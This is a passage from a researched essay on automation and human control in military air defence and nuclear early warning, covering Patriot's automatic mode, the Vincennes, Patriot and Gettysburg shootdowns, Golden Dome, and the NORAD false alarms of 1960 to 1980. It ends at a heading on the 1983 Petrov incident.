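Engineers started upgrading Patriot in 1988 to hit short-range ballistic missiles. In 1991, Iraq fired missiles of this type, known as Scuds, at Saudi Arabia and Israel. Patriot crews switched the system to automatic mode because, according to Hawley, intercepting a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for a person to take part directly.

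Officials credited Patriot with destroying 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report later put the share below 9%. Part of the gap arose because officials counted a success when a Patriot exploded within lethal range of a Scud, whether or not it destroyed the Scud. There were stories of Patriot crews nearly firing on friendly aircraft, but they did not shoot any down.

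Hawley writes that the Army came home "very full of itself" about Patriot and went on using automatic mode. In 1992 he reviewed the research on how people supervise automated systems, concluded that the Army was heading for trouble, and argued for caution without success. The Army then gave operators less training and staffed crews with less experienced people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

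Patriot is the clearest case of a war changing what a military treats as normal. Automatic mode had supporters in the Army from the start, and the software was already in the system, but the Army kept its guidance against using it through seven years of peace and dropped it only when faced with Scuds in 1991. The case for automation in that war applied to ballistic missiles. In the next war, the Army also relied on automatic mode against what Hawley calls "related threats", although tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. In the model from the previous section, the Army lowered its estimate of *c*, the cost of accidents, after one short war in which it had also misjudged how well the weapon worked.

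Much of this history comes from Hawley, who had warned against automatic mode and may remember the Army's confidence as greater than it was. But the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also found after 2003 that Patriot's operating procedure had been "largely automatic" and that crews had learned to trust the software.

The Army has been slower to give up fully automatic operation than it was to adopt it. In 2011 Hawley described the Army as backing away from the mode, "albeit slowly". After the second shoot-down in 2003, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, stopped them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. Such restrictions make accidents less likely, but a ballistic missile may land before permission arrives.

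Some defences against ballistic missiles have been able to leave the decision to fire to people. According to early reports on Israel's Arrow, which entered service in 2000, its computers tracked the missile and officers decided when to launch. Arrow 2 interceptors can reach 90 km, compared with about 20 km for Patriot against ballistic missiles, which probably gives the officers more time. But Arrow also has a fully automatic mode.

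### Has practice lowered the standard?

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that people have gradually lost control over air defence in many countries. They studied 28 systems: 11 short-range systems for last-ditch defence, 11 that protect a wider area, and six built against ballistic missiles. At least 60 states have operated these systems. They cite a 2017 estimate from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that 89 states have air-defence systems of some kind.

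For each system, they looked at what the machine does and how upgrades had changed it. Where they could, they also recorded how many targets it handles at once and how long it takes to go from detecting a target to firing in automatic mode. Five of the short-range systems take around six seconds. Russia's S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once.

Bode and Watts trace modern air defence back to the interwar years. Naval gunners in the Second World War still followed each aircraft by eye, even when the gunsight corrected their aim. Since then, successive upgrades have moved operators from controlling weapons to watching them. No government announced a new standard, but Bode and Watts think long practice has created an unspoken norm that a person with a few seconds to object counts as being in control. They worry that this will undermine United Nations talks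 on requiring "meaningful human control" of weapons, because states will arrive with low expectations. The British government, for example, told Parliament in 2014 that a human assesses every target and authorises every release of weapons in UK operations, even where a defensive system such as Phalanx finds the target by itself.

Bode and Watts have good evidence that machines have taken on more of the work, but weaker evidence of how much control operators have lost. A six-second reaction time is how quickly the machine can respond, and the operator may have longer than that to decide. If a missile is 30 seconds away, a system that can respond in six seconds leaves more time to think than one that needs 20. Their catalogue is built from brochures and press reports, and they acknowledge that it can't show how often crews use automatic mode, because rules of engagement are mostly secret.

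Some upgrades have also given operators more tasks or more information. Phalanx gained its consoles for identifying boats and helicopters, and Crotale, a French system, gained an infrared camera that lets its crew see whether a radar contact is an aircraft or a toy drone. Bode and Watts, however, argue that militaries have changed procedures and training after fatal mistakes without reconsidering whether to keep automating. Evidence from Patriot partly supports this. Hawley found that training had changed after 2003 but was still too short, and that crews in later software tests made the same kinds of mistake.

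### Defensive, local and bounded

Many people who dislike autonomous weapons do not object to these systems. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty against such weapons, wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Iron Dome seem to stay within meaningful human control. Its reasons were that they work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, attack munitions rather than people, and let a person override them. Scharre suggested in his letter that the United States might accept full autonomy in defence while requiring a person to authorise each target in an attack. Hawley himself thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, and warns that operators who trust the machine too little can also cause a disaster.

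This is persuasive for a Phalanx gun firing at a missile two miles from its own ship, but less so for larger systems. The S-400's longest-range missile can reach 400 km, which is hardly "local". Patriot and Aegis can shoot at aircraft carrying people. Russia's arms export agency even advertises a short-range naval gun, the AK-630M-2, for use against exposed troops on shore. The limits also depend on where and how a commander uses the system, which can change in wartime without a new weapon.

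### Golden Dome

The largest current plan is Golden Dome, an American programme to defend the whole country against missiles, partly with interceptors in orbit. General Michael Guetlein, who runs it, said at a conference on 14 September 2026 that its command and control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become steadily more automated as the threat accelerated. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, quote these remarks and argue that once an attack starts, nobody will have time to decide on each shot. Within seconds, the software would have to identify decoys, assign interceptors to missiles, and select which missiles to leave for a later layer of defence. Gopalaswamy and Dant support the programme but think its supporters have paid too little attention to this problem.

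Guetlein is announcing in advance the kind of change that Patriot crews made in 1991. That is an improvement in one respect, because the programme can test and debate the automatic settings before a war. But his remarks don't specify who would judge that the threat had accelerated, or who would reduce the automation afterwards.

Congress faced a similar plan in 1987, when the Reagan administration hoped to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. Congress barred federal agencies from supporting command systems that would let such defences fire on missiles early in their flight "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Bode and Watts treated the law as still in force in 2021 and applied it to Patriot, but its wording fits Golden Dome's orbiting interceptors much better, since Patriot attacks missiles near the end of their flight. Even for those interceptors,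 the law may not require much, because an officer who released the whole system for ten minutes would arguably have made an affirmative decision. In Hawley's experience, officials have considered similar requirements met by little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

Golden Dome is still at an early stage. Its first large-scale tests focused on command-and-control software and the links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). The programme's leader has warned that it will not exist unless Congress makes its funding a priority (Novelly, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*, 2026). Senior officers expect AI to have a key role in the command system (Aviation Week, *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*), but that role may not include deciding when to fire.

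Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that Golden Dome's command system could spread to American forces overseas. The Army similarly reused logic written for Safeguard in Patriot. Software designed to defend the American homeland against missiles would then operate in skies that might be full of airliners and allied aircraft, so forces abroad would need to test it again there before letting it fire by itself.

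## Why have automated air defences shot down the wrong aircraft?

Aegis and Patriot have each shot down the wrong aircraft, in skies as crowded as those where Golden Dome's software may one day operate. In the deadliest case, the Aegis data were right, but people misread them and a captain turned the firing key. The Patriot shoot-downs happened differently, as did one over the Red Sea in 2024.

### Iran Air 655

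On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when a scheduled Iran Air flight to Dubai took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with Iran's air force. Seven minutes later, the *Vincennes* shot down the Airbus with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis system recorded the position, speed, altitude and transponder code of the aircraft it tracked. In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared these recordings with what the crew remembered seeing and saying. Distances in the table are in nautical miles.

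| Time (UTC) | Distance | Altitude on the tapes | What the crew did or believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 ft | An operator has labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | Another operator reports a military transponder code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft | The captain tells headquarters he will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away. One officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
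| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 ft | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft | Altitude reports are still correct, but within the next minute an operator begins to report a descent |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 ft | The ship fires. Several operators later recall an altitude of about 7,800 ft |

In 1988, the captain of the USS Vincennes, Will Rogers, decided to fire on Iran Air Flight 655; the ship did not launch the missiles automatically. The airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it, and the ship's Aegis combat system recorded the climb throughout. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who investigated the shootdown, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone.

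The crew's belief that the aircraft was an F-14 began with a real radio signal. An operator was using a separate device to query transponders, and it picked up replies from an area that had to be set by hand. When the airliner flew on, the area stayed over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty thought that a military aircraft on the ground there had replied, and that unusual atmospheric conditions had carried the signal to the ship. The code matched one that intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Aegis never linked that code to the airliner, but the operator announced an F-14 over the ship's internal circuit, and most of the crew accepted the identification.

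The reports of a descent are harder to explain. One operator, convinced that an F-14 was attacking, called out falling altitudes whenever the circuit was free and was eventually shouting. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously bend the evidence to fit what they expect. Fogarty also thought the operator might have read out the distance, which was falling, instead of the altitude. The officer advising Rogers on air defence had the correct altitude on his console but did not check it, and said afterwards that he had no reason to doubt his colleagues.

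Another explanation puts more of the blame on the software. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) describes a reconstruction by the naval officer Kristen Dotterway. The *Vincennes* first gave the airliner the track number 4474, and Aegis then changed it to 4131, which another American ship, USS *Sides*, was using for the same aircraft. The old number passed to an American naval aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman, so anyone who asked for 4474 would have seen an aircraft coming down. In her account, Aegis had correct data on both aircraft but changed the airliner's number without warning anyone. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up over the number 4131, but his own timeline shows that an operator called up 4474 for five seconds at 06:52 and got an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. The ship later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it was about 380. This makes Dotterway's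 account more plausible, though it does not prove that the crew member who reported the descent had looked at the wrong aircraft.

The displays also made the mistake easy. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude, and the smaller consoles gave it only as a number, without indicating whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, told Ding that he had pressed for an indicator of climb and descent in the 1970s. His managers refused, partly because the display was already crowded and the radar might not measure the change precisely enough. After the shoot-down, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that the Navy look into adding such an indicator.

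Senior officers disagreed about whether a correct altitude report would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal", but Crowe doubted it. Rogers had less than five minutes to act after learning of the threat, the aircraft was coming straight at him from a military airfield during a battle, and it had not answered his warnings. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 label, the crew would still have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile".

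The captain of the *Sides*, about 18 miles away, saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it harmless. He noted, among other things, that it was giving off no fighter radar signals. His decision was easier because his ship was not in the gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for it.

The airliner's failure to answer American challenges was weak evidence that it was hostile. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*, the UN's civil aviation agency found that only one of the challenges was coded specifically for that flight, and that the *Vincennes* could not listen to the pilots talking to air traffic control. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy after take-off to monitor the distress frequency.

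The crew's errors also reached the public. Crowe at first described an aircraft diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts, but the tapes later showed that he was wrong.

### The Tornado and the F-18

Both of Patriot's shoot-downs in Iraq in 2003 were friendly fire, which military reports call fratricide. In both cases, the machine's output was wrong from the start.

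A British Tornado was returning from a mission on 23 March when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like Patriot's. Britain's Ministry of Defence later found that the criteria for this class were very broad because they had to cover many kinds of missile. The battery's crew queried the aircraft's transponder and got no answer, and the British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's equipment had probably failed. Classification and identification should have been separate safeguards, but missiles carry no transponder, so the lack of a reply seemed to confirm the misclassification. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, which Hawley calls a permissible act of self-defence, and both airmen died.

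Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, note that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the wrong target. The Tornado shootdown seems to be one of these, which would mean that a human in the loop approved the system's mistake.

Commanders then added a safeguard. They left Patriot in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. This was meant to give people a second look at each target, and about a week later it failed. Hawley describes how:

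1. Electromagnetic interference between radars created a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. The officer directing several batteries from battalion headquarters wanted to prepare for a possible launch and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."
3. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired at the false track.
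4. The interceptor, designed to hit its target directly, switched on its own seeker near the predicted position. It found no missile there, but it did find a US Navy F-18.

The pilot died. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they were shooting at an aircraft. In semi-automatic mode the order would have been harmless, since someone would still have had to authorise the shot. The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and relied on hindsight.

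### Two in eleven

Hawley says that two of Patriot's 11 "ballistic missile engagements" in that war, or 18%, were friendly fire. The label cannot be right, because the system mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, not a ballistic missile. The figure makes sense if the 11 include engagements of every kind, two against friendly aircraft and nine against real Iraqi missiles.

Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%. The count includes one from two days after the Tornado's loss, when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt. The incident was a case of dangerous confusion, but it should not be counted among Patriot's shots because Patriot did not fire.

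Both ratios leave out the friendly aircraft that Patriot correctly ignored, so they measure how often a launch hit the wrong thing rather than how often Patriot misjudged a friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board put the number of coalition flights in the war at about 41,000. Suppose each flight passed one Patriot battery, and the software mistook one aircraft in 10,000 for a missile. It would have misidentified about four aircraft. If it also recognised all nine real missiles, nearly a third of the objects it called missiles would be friendly aircraft. A crew could therefore have good reason to doubt a missile report even from a system that was almost always right about aircraft.

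### Airliners shot down by hand

Crews have made similar mistakes with much less help from software. On 17 July 2014, a Buk missile fired from separatist-held territory in eastern Ukraine destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, killing 298 people. International investigators traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade. The launcher was apparently working alone, without the separate search radar and command vehicle that normally show a Buk crew more of the sky. The crew chose the target and fired, possibly believing it was a Ukrainian military aircraft.

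On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an air-defence crew near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 and killed 176 people. According to Iran, the crew had moved their Tor launcher without realigning it, so an airliner leaving Tehran seemed to be approaching from a different direction. The operator could not reach the command post and fired without the permission the rules required.

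Poor information, fear and isolation were enough to cause both airliner shootdowns. They may also cause accidents involving highly automated systems, so a system's automation does not by itself establish what went wrong.

### The Red Sea and Kuwait

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The first jet's crew of two ejected just before the missile reached them. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile of the kind that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had been launching that night.

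The *Gettysburg* also used Aegis, but its crew lacked data that the *Vincennes* crew had. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's Identification Friend or Foe equipment had failed repeatedly, and the operators on duty did not know it was not working. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks. The ship had reduced its main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar plane overhead also had faults.

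Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that people on the *Gettysburg* believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship's system listed the two jets as "unknown". After the first report of an engagement, a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us", but almost five minutes passed before the officer supervising the watch gave the order to cease fire.

The Navy's investigators found that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him. The published findings indicate that a person, not an automatic mode, made the decision to fire, although the Navy blacked out many of the conclusions. Faulty equipment clearly deprived the crew of the usual ways to recognise their own aircraft, and they went on assuming the equipment worked.

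Much less is known about the incident in Kuwait, where three American F-15E fighters went down on 2 March 2026 local time during the US campaign against Iran. All six crew members survived. U.S. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences, which suggested a ground-based system such as Patriot. But Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* describes preliminary findings that suggest a single Kuwaiti fighter fired three missiles. If so, the incident is not evidence about automatic ground-based air defence. Neither account establishes what part, if any, automation played.

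### Accidents that are bound to happen

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that some systems will have accidents however careful people are. He called these "normal accidents". Such systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways operators cannot foresee, and tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. The remedies conflict, because tight coupling calls for central rules while complexity calls for people on the spot to use their own judgment. The political scientist Scott Sagan later applied Perrow's idea to nuclear weapons.

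The F-18 shootdown is the best example of an accident with several causes that nobody had planned for in combination: a radar fault, a launcher setting, an officer's choice of words and a missile's seeker. Commanders had introduced the launcher setting as a safeguard after the previous accident. The false track might have caused a launch even without that setting, but because of it, an officer who was only trying to prepare gave the signal to fire.

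The theory explains the Tornado shootdown less well because, as Ding points out, testers already knew Patriot might mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. How well it explains the *Vincennes* depends largely on whether Dotterway is right about the track numbers. If she is, an obscure interaction between two ships' computers misled the crew, much as Perrow would expect. If an operator misread a console, the theory adds little.

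### Training and organisation

A general who wrote to Hawley's laboratory after the 2003 accidents described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are bad at this kind of work even when well trained. The Army's shortened training taught crews fixed drills, which qualified them for duty but gave them little practice with unusual cases. He thinks an automated system operated by such a crew is in practice fully automatic.

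Some organisations run dangerous equipment with few accidents. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations, and often cite nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks as examples. Staff in these organisations stay alert to small faults, and leaders defer to whoever knows most about a problem. Hawley says Patriot units have never met this standard.

Kahn and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, test how much organisation matters by comparing two military services that have similar machines.

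| | Aegis (Navy) | Patriot (Army) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling aircraft | By hand, or by rules that the crew can switch on separately | By hand or automatically |
| Help with firing | One setting alerts the crew to threats and leaves them to fire | Semi-automatic mode does the same |
| Firing by itself | Another setting fires unless someone stops it | Automatic mode does the same |
| Official preference | Several qualified sailors help to identify a track, and can do so by hand even in automatic mode | Guidance from 2002 makes automatic mode the default |
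| Attitude taught | Equipment can fail, and the operator is responsible | React quickly and trust the system |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army tended to rely on the machine and the Navy on the human, and that each approach led to disaster at least once. The comparison is good evidence that a machine's design does not determine how much authority it gets, but it explains the *Vincennes* less well. They take that case as a sign that crews taught to be sceptical of a system can also fail, but the manual they quote dates from 1991, three years after the shoot-down, and may partly reflect it. They also write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, whereas Crowe stressed that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. Fogarty's witnesses expressed little distrust of Aegis, but they trusted one another and did not check its data.

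The Red Sea case, which happened a month after Kahn and colleagues published, further weakens the contrast they drew, because a Navy crew put too much faith in failing equipment. The same 1991 manual warned that identification equipment might malfunction, but it also told crews who were short of time and had received no correct reply to "assume that the contact is an enemy", so a crew taught to doubt its equipment would not necessarily be slower to shoot.

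Organisational failings still explain much of what happened on the *Gettysburg*. The ship was in charge of air defence for the carrier's group but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it, and the crew took no part in planning that day's strikes. People knew about the equipment faults but did not properly report them to their superiors. Each of these failings could also have happened on a ship with no automatic mode.

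### Software that crews saw too late

Ding thinks both explanations start too late, once the weapon is in service, and looks instead at how the Pentagon buys software. Under the "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and the people who will operate it try it near the end. By then a confusing display or a bad rule costs too much to change. Jaffe recalled that the Navy would discuss RCA's written requirements for Aegis at a single meeting lasting a few hours.

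The Tornado case fits this account best. The Army neither corrected the fault that testers had found nor taught crews about it. Patriot's trouble identifying friendly aircraft had also shown up in exercises, and the Defense Science Board said it "remains puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a fix. Ding argues that even experienced operators could have done little in one minute with a wrong label. That seems right about the minute itself, but a crew that knew of the fault might have doubted the label sooner.

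For the *Vincennes*, Ding points to the missing altitude indicator and a government audit of Aegis's sea trials. The audit was published three weeks after the shoot-down but drew on interviews done before it. Auditors found that crews in the trials could work out roughly when and from where a mock attack would come. Unlike Rogers's crew, they therefore did not have to judge an ambiguous aircraft in the middle of another fight. Fogarty's report names Rogers dozens of times and, by Ding's count, never mentions RCA.

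The *Gettysburg* case also gives Ding some support. Navy officials found that the software problem with identification affected ships across the fleet, so replacing one captain would not remove it. The Navy has spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis since the incident.

Ding's evidence, however, comes from only three accidents and one success, a flight-planning tool that the US Air Force developed with constant feedback from users and relied on during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. That tool is a poor comparison for a missile system because most scheduling errors cause delays, not deaths. Aegis and Patriot crews have also used waterfall software for decades, mostly without shooting down friendly or civilian aircraft. Procurement can explain why the Patriot system that shot down the Tornado had a particular fault, but not why the British aircraft's transponder failed on the same night.

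## How often has nuclear early warning raised false alarms, and what stopped them?

Officers who watch for nuclear attack have usually had more time than the Patriot crew that fired on the British Tornado, as well as a second kind of sensor to consult, and they have needed both. Between January 1979 and June 1980, American officers conferred 147 times about possible missile threats to North America, and none of the threats was an attack. In the best-documented alarms, officers caught the error because the sensors did not support the attack shown on a screen. In 1960 and 1983, an officer's idea of how a war would begin seems to have mattered more than the sensor checks.

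### The warning chain

Two American senators investigated the warning system in 1980 after a run of false alarms. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describe how a warning of a Soviet attack would build up:

1. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch, and software compares it with earlier recordings of Soviet missiles.
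2. Radars on the ground pick up the missile itself. Pave Paws radars find missiles from submarines within minutes. BMEWS, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, finds missiles from Soviet silos several minutes after launch.
3. Computers combine the data at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD sends the results to the Pentagon, to a reserve command post in Maryland and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.
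4. Duty officers at the four command posts confer, and bring in more senior people if the threat persists.

Independent confirmation, which the American military calls "dual phenomenology", means checking a warning against a sensor that works on a different physical principle. Sunlight on a cloud may look like a rocket flame to an infrared detector, but it doesn't produce the radar echo of an incoming missile. An old rocket stage falling out of orbit gives a good radar echo, but it has no burning motor for an infrared detector to pick up.

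The order in which sensors report an attack is a further check. In June 1978 a computer error at one radar set off a seven-minute alarm. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told the White House that an attack had been very unlikely from the beginning, because that radar should have been among the last to detect one (Odom 1978, *Daily Report Item*). The Pentagon rang Odom whenever an alarm became serious.

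Making the satellites less sensitive would reduce false alarms but increase the risk of missing a real attack, which is Schelling's problem of the bomber and the seagull. Officers also have little time to check a warning. A missile from a Soviet silo took about 30 minutes to arrive, but one from a submarine took less and could destroy radars and command posts. Officers therefore had to assume that the whole system would still be working for only the first part of an attack.

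### Nearly seven conferences a day

Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences that the command posts held in the 18 months to the end of June 1980.

| Conference | Who joins | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
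| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | 0 |

No one had ever convened a missile attack conference before 1979 either. Most of the 147 involved single detections that deserved a second look. They were becoming more frequent, with 78 in all of 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980. Computers and communications equipment also produced false messages. NORAD's spokesmen thought this happened two or three times a year, but nobody kept records before June 1980.

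Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the West Coast detected a rocket stage falling out of orbit and reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, called it "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeat its confidence and wonder how to use the last four or five minutes. The rules required the duty officer to bring in Brzezinski and the defence secretary. He held off because no second radar had confirmed the track, and then the predicted time of impact passed. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands for training. The possible paths of one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on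 Missile Warning*.

The GAO, Congress's auditor, lists a fifth such conference, on 6 June 1980, in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). This is probably a mistake, because a White House memo from the same day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that the alarm stayed below that level.

### The Moon, October 1960

In October 1960, the new BMEWS radar in Greenland reported a missile attack after picking up echoes from the Moon. A radar works out distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds, far longer than one from a missile. If a computer matches that echo to a more recent pulse, it will place the object much too close.

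The United States had no infrared warning satellites in operation to check the alert against. According to Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular history page, NORAD's deputy commander, Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, and Slemon called off the alert because the Soviet Union was unlikely to bomb its own leader. The Khrushchev story needs a better source. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on an official history, supports only that the echoes occurred and that people quickly understood the report to be false.

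### A simulated attack, 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack because simulation data had entered the live system. According to the U.S. Space Force, the simulation was part of a test of new warning software and was meant to run on an off-line backup system. Many accounts still repeat newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape, which the Archive calls a distortion. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his investigators could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

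NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines. This was a realistic simulation, so the display alone gave officers little reason to doubt it. They recognised the false alarm by checking the sensor data, as Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained to Carter in a report that Odom (1979) forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm*. The radars were working normally and had detected no missiles, and the satellites showed no launches. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon received some of this data directly rather than through NORAD, and noticed the mismatch within a minute. By Brown's account, they had conclusively rejected the warning in less than six minutes.

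Meanwhile ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Accounts differ on what the nuclear forces did. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that no nuclear forces went to a higher alert. Brown's account is more likely to be right. He wanted to reassure the president, but he was writing in secret, within two weeks, to someone who could check what he said.

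Accounts of the timing also differ. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that eight minutes passed before NORAD declared its confidence that no attack was under way. According to a later National Security Archive headline, NORAD decided after eight minutes that an attack *was* under way, which is inconsistent with both Brown's report and the Foundation's.

Before the alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds. Afterwards, NORAD got a $16 million test centre outside the mountain.

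### Brzezinski's night call

The most famous story about the November 1979 false alarm may describe a different one. Robert Gates, a White House aide who later ran the CIA, heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. One minute before he planned to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no missiles.

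The Archive's 2012 account and UPI (2019) both date the calls to Brzezinski to 9 November 1979. But histories usually place that day's false alarm at about 8:50 a.m. Colorado time, and it lasted under six minutes, which left little time for three calls. The alarm of 3 June 1980 fits better. It began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and lasted half an hour, and its false missile counts jumped from 200 to 2,020. According to the television station WTXL, Brzezinski himself gave the date as 19 November 1979 in a 2013 interview, which matches neither alarm. A call of this kind probably took place, most likely in June 1980.

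### Zeros and twos, June 1980

NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a chip in the machine that assembled these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos, so 000 could become 002 or 200.

The first sign of trouble came on 28 May 1980, when a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) contains Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account to President Carter of the false alarm on 3 June. SAC's display showed two missiles and then 200, and in less than two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles.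 The Pentagon's screen stayed clear for 12 minutes, then showed 200 missiles and, shortly afterwards, 220 more, all of which had supposedly landed already.

NORAD's own screens showed nothing, because they received their data by another route. NORAD could therefore easily say that there was no attack, but it struggled to understand what the other command posts were describing because it could not see what it was sending them. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why every command post soon distrusted the numbers: the sensors had detected nothing, the missiles did not appear in any order an attack would follow, and the posts were seeing different things.

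Some precautions continued after officers knew the alarm was false. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone understood there was no threat. But the conference procedure included preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off, and the plane left after NORAD had confirmed that the alarm was false.

Three days later NORAD ran the computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the fault came back. Engineers had added software to block false messages, but it failed to catch them. SAC's crews started their engines again.

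Officials blamed a chip that cost 46 cents, though Brown told a surprised Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again in tests. GAO partly blamed the software, which made too few checks on outgoing warnings. This diagnosis is more useful, because some chips will always fail and a simple check could have caught this failure. NORAD then changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack, and installed a display of what it was sending. SAC also stopped responding automatically. According to a NORAD talking paper, Budura (1980), *3/6 June False Indications*, SAC would no longer prepare its forces until NORAD expressed at least medium confidence in a warning or the sensors' own data supported it.

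### Petrov, September 1983

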